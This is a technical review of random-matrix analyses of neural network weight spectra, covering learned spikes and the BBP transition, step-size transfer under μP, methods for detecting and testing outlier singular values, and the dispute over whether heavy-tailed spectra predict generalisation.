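If the responses are zero and there is only one update, this reduces to the classical formula. For a square layer with initial weights of variance 1, it reads

1/G(z) − 1 = s²

where G(z) is the average of 1/(z − t) over the initial bulk and s is the strength of the spike. The responses are thus the correction for dependence on the initial weights.

The bulk stays as it was at initialisation if S is fixed while the width grows. Up to S outliers can leave it, but usually far fewer do because successive updates point in similar directions. Lauditi and colleagues define the BBP time as the first training step at which the determinant condition has a solution.

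The result has been applied to two kinds of network. The first is a nonlinear network of any depth whose width goes to infinity while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed. For a tanh network with three hidden layers, ten input dimensions and the target z + z²/2, the predicted largest eigenvalues of the hidden weights closely followed those of the trained network. The theory also tracked the irregular path of the largest eigenvalue when training used small batches.

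The second is a deep linear network in the proportional limit, with random inputs and a few outputs. It can't learn nonlinear functions, but its loss and spectrum depend on N/d and n/d, a dependence that is absent in an infinitely wide network. With C outputs, up to C outliers separate from the fixed bulk of the spectrum.

The number of operations needed to compute the determinant grows as S³, so the exact calculation isn't practical for long runs. A thousand steps with batches of 128 would give a matrix with more than 500,000 rows.

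### Width scaling and step sizes that transfer

People who train large models often tune the step size on a small one, which works only if the best step size doesn't change with width. Lauditi and colleagues compare two ways of scaling a network.

- The maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, divides the output by rN, where r is a constant that controls how much the features change. The network of Ba and colleagues uses the same scaling.
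- The neural tangent scaling divides the output by √N, which amounts to setting r = 1/√N. It makes very wide networks lazy.

A hidden layer's update is ηr/√N times a sum of matrices gφᵀ. The vectors g and φ each have length about √N, so the update has strength of order ηr√N. The initial weights have singular values of up to 2√N. The spike's strength relative to the bulk is therefore about ηr, which does not depend on N in μP but falls as 1/√N under the neural tangent scaling. With neural tangent scaling, a spike at twice the threshold in a network of width 500 would be at the threshold at width 2,000.

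To see why this affects the step size, consider gradient descent on a loss with curvature λ. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so training is stable only if η < 2/λ. For squared loss, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is a good measure of the largest curvature. In a two-layer linear network, f(x) = w·Wx/(rN), that kernel is proportional to

xᵀ (WᵀW/N + (|w|²/N) · I) x′

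Its eigenvalues are those of the weight covariance, all shifted by the same constant. The largest is therefore the weight covariance's outlier eigenvalue plus this constant, so the spike determines the largest stable step size. If the outlier is the same at every width, the largest stable step size is too.

In the linear networks of Lauditi and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue rises during training until it reaches the stability limit, a state called the edge of stability. After the BBP time, its growth in μP is almost the same for every N/d, and the largest stable step varies only slightly with width, as the outlier theory predicts. Under the neural tangent scaling, both the growth and the largest stable step depend strongly on N/d. The loss still changes with width in these networks, so the step size transfers in μP even though the networks don't all behave identically.

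This is a convincing explanation of what sets the largest usable step size. But practitioners want the step size that gives the lowest final loss, and they train large models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, for which the simple limit 2/λ does not hold.

### Tests on image and language models

Lauditi and colleagues also looked for a fixed bulk with a few outliers in three kinds of ordinary network, all in μP. They didn't solve their equations for these architectures, so the experiments test whether this pattern appears, but not the predicted positions of the outliers.

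| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | convolutional, 5 residual blocks | ResNet-18 | transformer, 6 layers |
| Width | 256 to 2,048 channels | 256 channels | 192 to 1,536 |
| Outputs | 10 | 1,000 | about 50,000 |
| Optimiser | plain SGD | Adam | Adam, weight decay 0.1 |
| Training | 1,000 steps of 128 images | up to about a million images | 4 billion tokens |
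| Spectrum | fixed bulk, a few outliers | bulk shifts left, tail on the right | whole bulk changes |

For the convolutional networks, they unfolded each weight tensor into a matrix and computed its singular values. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the bulk of the singular values did not move, and the few outliers followed nearly the same path at every width, so even the network with 256 channels behaved much like the one with 2,048.

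The agreement is better than the theory guarantees. The proof assumes a fixed number of rank-one updates as the width grows, but a thousand steps with batches of 128 produce up to 128,000 such updates, many times the width of the layer. The updates must have stayed close to a low-dimensional space, which is plausible for a task with ten classes.

In the ImageNet network, the test loss began to fall after about 100,000 images. The whole spectrum of the hidden layer shown changed, with most singular values moving down and a tail growing beyond the original edge. The effect was even stronger in the language models. These had between 3 and 24 attention heads, with 64 dimensions per head, and a fixed bulk with a few outliers did not describe the trained weights at any width.

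### Many outputs relative to the width

Lauditi and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of outputs, because each output contributes its own direction to the gradient. Ten directions are few compared with a width of 256, but a language model with 50,000 possible tokens and a width of 768 has about 65 outputs per hidden dimension. Its update can have full rank, in which case no set of spikes is separate from the bulk. The bulk itself then has to change, as in the random matrix results on extensively many spikes.

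They capture this in a linear network with C outputs, where C grows in proportion to N and d. With unlimited data, one gradient step gives

W = W₀ + (r/√C) · AB

where A is the N × C matrix of output weights, B is the C × d target matrix, and r now includes the step size. At initialisation, W₀, A and B are independent, so the dependence problem doesn't arise. If the network is also much wider than its input, WᵀW/N becomes

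I + r² · BᵀB/C

Before the step, all its eigenvalues are 1. Afterwards, the upper edge of the spectrum is at

1 + r²(1 + √(d/C))²

The ratio C/d determines the shape of the spectrum. For r = 1 and C = 0.1d, 90% of the eigenvalues stay at 1 and the other 10% form a band between 5.7 and 18.3. For C = 4d, all of them lie between 1.25 and 3.25.

Lauditi and colleagues find that the spectra of this model qualitatively resemble those of trained language models. However, the toy model moves eigenvalues up, while most of the ImageNet spectrum moved down. The normalisation may explain this difference. With C = 0.1d, the average eigenvalue doubles, so dividing the spectrum by its average would move the 90% of eigenvalues at 1 to 0.5 and leave a tail on the right. Weight decay would also move the bulk down, because it shrinks all the weights.

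The experiments don't establish that the number of outputs is the cause. The CIFAR-10 networks used plain SGD, while the ImageNet and language models used Adam. The language models also used weight decay and trained for much longer. Kothapalli and colleagues found that Adam can turn a spike and a bulk into a heavy tail even if the target has only one direction. Training the same network with the same optimiser on 10, 100 and 1,000 classes would be a more direct test.

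Step sizes may still transfer when there are many outputs, because the upper edge of the bulk can settle as the width grows. In the two-layer toy model, for large N/d, it exceeds its infinite-width value by a fraction of about

(d/N) · [√c + c/(r²(1 + √c))], with c = C/d

For c = 4 and r = 1 the bracket is 3.3, so the edge is within 10% of its limit once N is about 33 times d. Convergence is slower for smaller r.

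This calculation covers only the first step, because the matrices are no longer independent from the second step on. Lauditi and colleagues leave the correlations between layers to future work. The toy model also assumes that the targets for different outputs are equally strong and unrelated to each other, which is unlikely for language, where some tokens are far more common than others. Targets of unequal strength could produce a heavy tail instead of a shifted bulk, as they do in quadratic networks.

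## Checking a trained network for learned spikes

Someone who downloads a trained network usually lacks the target direction and the initial weights, both of which are known in a simulation. They have to work out from the weight matrix W which singular values come from training and whether the corresponding directions are useful. This requires a null, a matrix showing what W would look like without any learned structure.

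### Fitting the bulk and counting outliers

The initial weights are the obvious null model if the developers saved them or the random seed. Comparing W with them reveals every change, including changes to the bulk, but they don't reliably show where the bulk ends after training. For example, the bulk of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,000 ends at 2. If training adds noise that raises this variance by 10%, the edge moves to 2.10, and about ten singular values from the bulk look like outliers when measured against the old edge. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) counts outliers using an edge computed from the initial variance, so such a change would affect its counts. Weight decay can cause the opposite error by shrinking the bulk and leaving real outliers below the old edge.

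One can avoid both errors by fitting the bulk to W itself. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compare two ways of doing this and find that they usually give similar results. The simpler one works as follows for an N × d matrix with N ≥ d, c = d/N and noise entries of variance σ²/N. (If N < d, transpose the matrix first.)

1. Sort the singular values and set aside the largest 20% and the smallest 20%, where learned structure is most likely.
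2. For each remaining singular value z_k, find the value p_k that has the same rank in a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with σ = 1.
3. Estimate σ as the sum of p_k·z_k divided by the sum of p_k².
4. Compute the edge of the bulk, with an allowance for finite size:

edge² = σ² · [(1 + √c)² + t · N^(−2/3) · c^(−1/6) · (1 + √c)^(4/3)]

5. Count the singular values above the edge.

Here t is a percentile of the Tracy–Widom law. For the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with σ = 1, setting t = 2.02 moves the edge from 2 to 2.013. The largest singular value of a pure noise matrix exceeds this corrected edge in 1% of cases.

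If z is an outlier divided by σ, the strength s of its spike, also divided by σ, follows from

s² = ½ · [z² − 1 − c + √((z² − 1 − c)² − 4c)]

and the overlap formulas for a spiked weight matrix then apply. They show how well the singular vector matches the spike that training added, which may itself have nothing to do with the target. The formulas work at small sizes too. For a spike of strength 2 in 100 × 200 matrices, Nishikawa and colleagues predicted an overlap of 0.86 and measured the same value in simulations.

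They also counted outliers in small image networks. The second layer of a fully connected network had 20 outliers among 512 singular values after training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 95 after training on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 outliers make up 19% of the singular values, which is enough to change the bulk, so the one-spike formulas are no longer reliable. The Marchenko–Pastur curve did fit the CIFAR-10 networks less well.

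### A false outlier from one large entry

Now set a single entry of the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix to 60 standard deviations. Its value is 60/√1,000 = 1.90. A matrix that is zero except for this entry has rank one, so the large entry acts as a spike of strength 1.90. The threshold is 1, and the outlier formula for a square matrix gives

1.90 + 1/1.90 = 2.42

This is far above the edge, although there is no feature behind it, only one very large weight.

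Shuffling the entries of W distinguishes the false outlier from a learned spike. Moving all the entries to random positions leaves the large entry just as large, so the recomputed singular values still include an outlier at about 2.42. A spike of the same strength spread evenly over the matrix also produces an outlier at 2.42, but it changes each entry by only 0.0019, or 6% of a standard deviation. These small changes produce an outlier only because they form a consistent pattern across rows and columns. Shuffling destroys the pattern, so the changes only raise the noise variance by 0.4%. This moves the edge to 2.004, and the outlier disappears.

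In general, a single entry produces an outlier once it exceeds about (Nd)^(1/4) standard deviations, which is 32 in this example. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) proves a sufficient condition for an outlier to survive shuffling, but an entry would need to reach 63 standard deviations to meet it here. The condition is not necessary, since an entry of 60 standard deviations fails it and still produces an outlier.

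Shuffling the entries also preserves a nonzero mean. In the same matrix, a mean of just over 3% of a standard deviation is enough to produce an outlier, so one should subtract the mean first.

The singular vectors provide a second check. For the large entry, both vectors have an overlap of 0.72 with a single coordinate, so each has an inverse participation ratio (the sum of the fourth powers of its entries) of at least 0.52. A random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions has a ratio of about 0.003.

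Shuffling can also make W appear to contain a spike when it doesn't. If some neurons have much longer weight vectors than others, the bulk of W is wider than that of the shuffled matrix. Shuffling only within each row avoids this problem because it keeps the length of each neuron's weight vector. An outlier that remains after shuffling may still be useful, since the network may depend on one large weight on an informative input.

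### Large entries and a fall in test accuracy

Prakash and Martin found outliers of this kind in networks that had stopped generalising. They studied grokking and kept training for much longer than usual after test accuracy had finally risen. One was a three-layer network with 200 neurons in each hidden layer, trained for ten million steps on 1,000 MNIST images to classify digits. The other was a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113.

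Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy eventually fell from an average of 97% to 68% on the addition task, and from 89% to 62% in one version of the digit task. Prakash and Martin describe this as a collapse to chance, which overstates the drop, because chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for addition. Before the drop, no layer had an outlier after its weights were shuffled. After the drop, the transformer had about five per layer. The first layer of the digit network contained a weight of −14.78, roughly 90 times the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights. By the (Nd)^(1/4) rule, a single weight of about 20 standard deviations would be enough to produce an outlier in a layer of that shape.

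The timing is striking, but it doesn't show that the large weights caused the fall in accuracy. A digit network trained with weight decay had two such outliers in its first layer and one in its second, yet its accuracy dropped only slightly. Prakash and Martin didn't remove the outliers to see whether accuracy recovered. They also observed that the top singular vector of the first layer came to resemble a figure 8, which they interpreted as memorisation of training examples. That pattern covers many pixels, so a single large entry can't explain it. The network may have had both large entries and memorised patterns.

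### Testing whether a direction matters

An outlier that disappears after shuffling reflects a real pattern in the weights, but the pattern may be unrelated to the task. The simplest test is to compute the squared correlation between the labels and t = v·x on held-out inputs. Here v is the outlier's singular vector, and x is the network's input for a first layer or the features entering the layer for a deeper one.

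In the one-step example with a centred ReLU target, n/d = 4 and η = 10, v has an overlap of 0.68 with the target direction. The squared correlation between t and the labels should then be 0.25 × 0.68 / 0.34 = 0.5. With 2,000 new inputs, it would be about 0.0005 for a direction unrelated to the target. New inputs are essential because v contains information about the training labels. Testing t² is also useful because t is uncorrelated with the labels if the target is even.

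With real data, a random direction can also correlate with the labels, so one needs to repeat the test with singular vectors from the bulk and with the top principal component of the inputs.

A correlation shows that t partly predicts the labels, but the network may not use t. To test whether it does, one can set the singular value to zero and measure accuracy without further training. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, kept only the outlier directions of the hidden activations in BERT, a language model, which removed about 81% of the parameters and raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average. But Ettori retrained the network after each projection, so it could have relearned what the projection removed.

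Even without retraining, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network learned the direction. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared an image network trained normally with one whose first two layers were frozen at their random initial values. In each network, they deleted the part of the first two layers that made up 80% of the sum of the singular values. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50% in the normal network and from 46% to random guessing in the partly frozen one. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers depended on their exact random values.

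A fairer test removes only what training added and leaves the initial weight matrix W₀ in place. It takes the singular value decomposition of ΔW = W − W₀ and subtracts individual terms from the trained matrix W.

### Why the change in weights can reveal more

Weak spikes are also easier to detect in ΔW, because the initial weights no longer hide them. At η = 3 in the one-step example, with d = 1,000 and N = 2,000, the spike has strength 1.04, which is too weak to produce an outlier in W. In ΔW, the only noise comes from fluctuations of the gradient, whose largest singular value is around 0.03, so the top singular vector reaches an overlap of nearly 0.75, the maximum the training data allow.

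Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found such a case in a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the lazy regime. The network reached 50.4% test accuracy, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training. Its second layer still had an almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, but resetting that layer to its initial weights lowered the accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something useful. This learning was visible in the difference matrix ΔW, where the singular vectors with the largest singular values had clearly non-random entries, while the others looked like noise.

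The bulk of ΔW need not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and in this experiment it didn't. A gap in the singular values, or the general outlier equation applied to the observed bulk, is therefore a better test for spikes than the edge formula above. With weight decay, ΔW also contains a multiple of W₀, because training has shrunk the initial weights. Subtracting κW₀ rather than W₀ from W removes most of this, where κ is the least-squares slope of the entries of W on those of W₀.

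### What trained networks look like

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney published an influential classification of weight spectra in 2021. According to Thamm and colleagues, Martin and Mahoney found a clear separation between a noise bulk and larger singular values in smaller or older networks, while state-of-the-art networks had a tail that resembled a power law. The classification now usually uses an exponent α, where the density of large eigenvalues x of WᵀW falls as x^(−α). In Prakash and Martin's version, a layer with α above 5 or 6 is close to random or has a bulk with a few spikes. Values between 2 and about 6 indicate a well-trained layer, and values below 2 indicate overfitting.

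Thamm and colleagues looked for where learned information is stored in the weight matrices of small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and large ones trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and VGG19. In a random matrix, neighbouring singular values repel each other in a characteristic way, and the entries of the singular vectors look Gaussian. After training, the spacings between singular values still matched the random prediction in every layer tested. Most singular vectors also looked random, and the clearest exceptions were those with the largest singular values. This supports the picture of a random bulk plus a few learned directions, at least for these image networks.

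They also tested whether the tails of eight layers follow power laws, and rejected this for six. An estimated α can still describe how far a spectrum extends, but it isn't evidence of a power law.

The method works only if the learned part of the weights differs from noise, for instance because it has low rank. Thamm and colleagues point out that if the target function is itself a network with random weights and a trained network copies it perfectly, the trained weights will look random even though they contain everything there is to learn.

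Language models have more complicated spectra. Staats and colleagues analysed BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and Llama-8B. The query, key and value matrices, which determine what each token attends to and what it passes on, generally had large outliers. The spectra of the attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur law. In Pythia, a late block had many more outliers than an early one.

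To test whether the outliers are meaningful, Staats and colleagues compared the singular vectors with the principal components of the activations entering each layer. In one BERT matrix, the best match for an outlier's vector had a cosine above 0.5 in 768 dimensions, where chance would give about 0.12. Vectors from the bulk matched much less closely. In Pythia, the large singular vectors had begun to align with the activations after only 1,000 training steps. These results show that the outliers follow structure in the activations, but not that this structure helps with prediction.

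They tested that by removing one tenth of the singular values at a time from each type of matrix in Pythia and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. But in the up- and down-projection matrices of the feed-forward layers, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle. These matrices aren't square, so their bulk has a lower edge above zero, and training can push singular values below that edge, where a search for outliers only above the bulk would miss them.

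Small singular values can also become important during fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned the model on a question-answering task, accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned first and removed the smallest tenth afterwards, accuracy fell sharply.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lauditi and colleagues, who found that the entire bulk changes in trained language models. The choice of null model may explain part of the difference. Staats and colleagues fit the variance separately for each matrix, so a bulk that has only changed its scale still appears to follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.

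### Does the spectrum predict generalisation?

Martin and Mahoney's work led to a stronger claim, that one can judge from a network's weights alone how well it generalises. This would be useful for models whose training data are secret. Researchers already use measures computed from the weights to decide which layers to prune and how to set learning rates.

Some of the support comes from *HTMuon* (2026), which modifies the Muon optimiser to produce heavier-tailed weights. In LLaMA and ResNet models, the modified optimiser gave a lower α in most layers and better performance. However, the LLaMA weights also had smaller norms, so the heavier tails may not explain the improvement.

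The most developed defence is by Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, with Mahoney as a co-author. From a Bayesian model of training, they derive a measure that uses only the weights W of the final layer. If u₁, …, u_m are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the measure is, apart from a constant,

½ · [λ · (average of u) − (average of log u) − log λ]

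Lower values of the measure should mean a better network. When λ was chosen separately for each network to minimise the measure, the measure had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy across a large set of image networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models.

The image result is fairly strong evidence of a correlation, although the measure failed for vision transformers and for networks that use dropout (switching off random neurons during training) before the final layer. The language-model results are much weaker evidence because, with only six models, random rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero about 18% of the time for one result and 10% for the other.

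Wilson and colleagues also report that the measure follows test error closely during training, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 for two image networks. This evidence is partly circular because they used the test error to choose λ. They set 1/λ to the average eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. For a given spectral shape, the measure is lowest when the average eigenvalue equals 1/λ, and the shape hardly changed during these runs, so the measure's minimum had to fall near that epoch. They acknowledge that choosing λ this way is a limitation.

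The measure also may not reward heavy tails at all. For a fixed average eigenvalue, it is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so it favours an even spectrum.

A month later, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) challenged the claim directly in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They first noted that several proposed measures depend on the overall size of the weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the output and α unchanged but changes every measure based on norms.

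One test of α used 100 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. The average α of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, inside the supposedly good range. The layers were then changed one at a time.

| Change to one layer | Effect on accuracy | Effect on α |
|---|---|---|
| Reset layer 3, 4 or 5 to its initial weights | falls by 1.4 to 1.9 points | often moves far outside the range 2 to 6 |
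| Replace any layer with new random weights | falls by about 87 points | similar spread of values |

Training layers 3 to 5, which had brought their α into the good range, thus added less than two points of accuracy. In tests that replaced single layers of ResNet34, a vision transformer and two sizes of GPT-2 with random weights, the average rank correlations between α and accuracy ranged from −0.13 to 0.01.

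Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks while holding α fixed at values from 2 to 6, 10 to 12, or 18 to 20. All three groups reached about 90% accuracy. The researchers suggest that trained networks tend to have α between 2 and 6 partly because of how people initialise them.

One objection is that ordinary training never produces a network with one randomised layer, so a measure could fail on such networks and still rank normally trained ones correctly. Wilson and colleagues tested the ranking of normally trained networks. Resetting a layer also preserves the network's function only approximately. Holding α fixed lowered every network's accuracy by about seven points, so that experiment may be weak evidence about normal training. Networks that started with α between 1 and 3 failed to generalise, which suggests that extreme spectra do matter.

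Still, the experiments show that a good α is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* also finds that the predictive power of the tail exponent depends mainly on whether the networks differ in data quality or in hyperparameters. Spectral measures may be useful for comparing similar networks trained in similar ways, but they can't replace a test on data.

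The number of outliers has the same weakness. When Nishikawa and colleagues increased the batch size from 64 to 256, most of the outliers in one layer disappeared, but test accuracy fell only from 98.43% to 98.24%.

### Which assumption has failed?

When a trained network doesn't match the spiked model, the kind of mismatch suggests which assumption to examine.

| Symptom | Assumption that has probably failed | What to check |
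|---|---|---|
| Outliers but no gain in accuracy | The spike points towards the target. If the outlier survives shuffling, the noise has large entries or a nonzero mean instead. | Subtract the mean, shuffle the entries, and correlate the direction with labels on new inputs |
| Gain but no outliers | The spike is strong enough to stand out from the initial weights. If ΔW has no outliers either, the learned part may not have low rank. | Analyse ΔW, and check whether the error is below the fixed-kernel bound, since a better linear fit can also explain a gain |
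| Deformed bulk | The number of spikes is small compared with the dimensions, or all noise entries have the same variance. | Count the large singular values of ΔW, and shuffle within rows |
| Heavy tail | The signal consists of a few directions that are clearly separate from the noise. | Test the power-law fit, and compare the spectrum with that of the layer's inputs and with earlier checkpoints |
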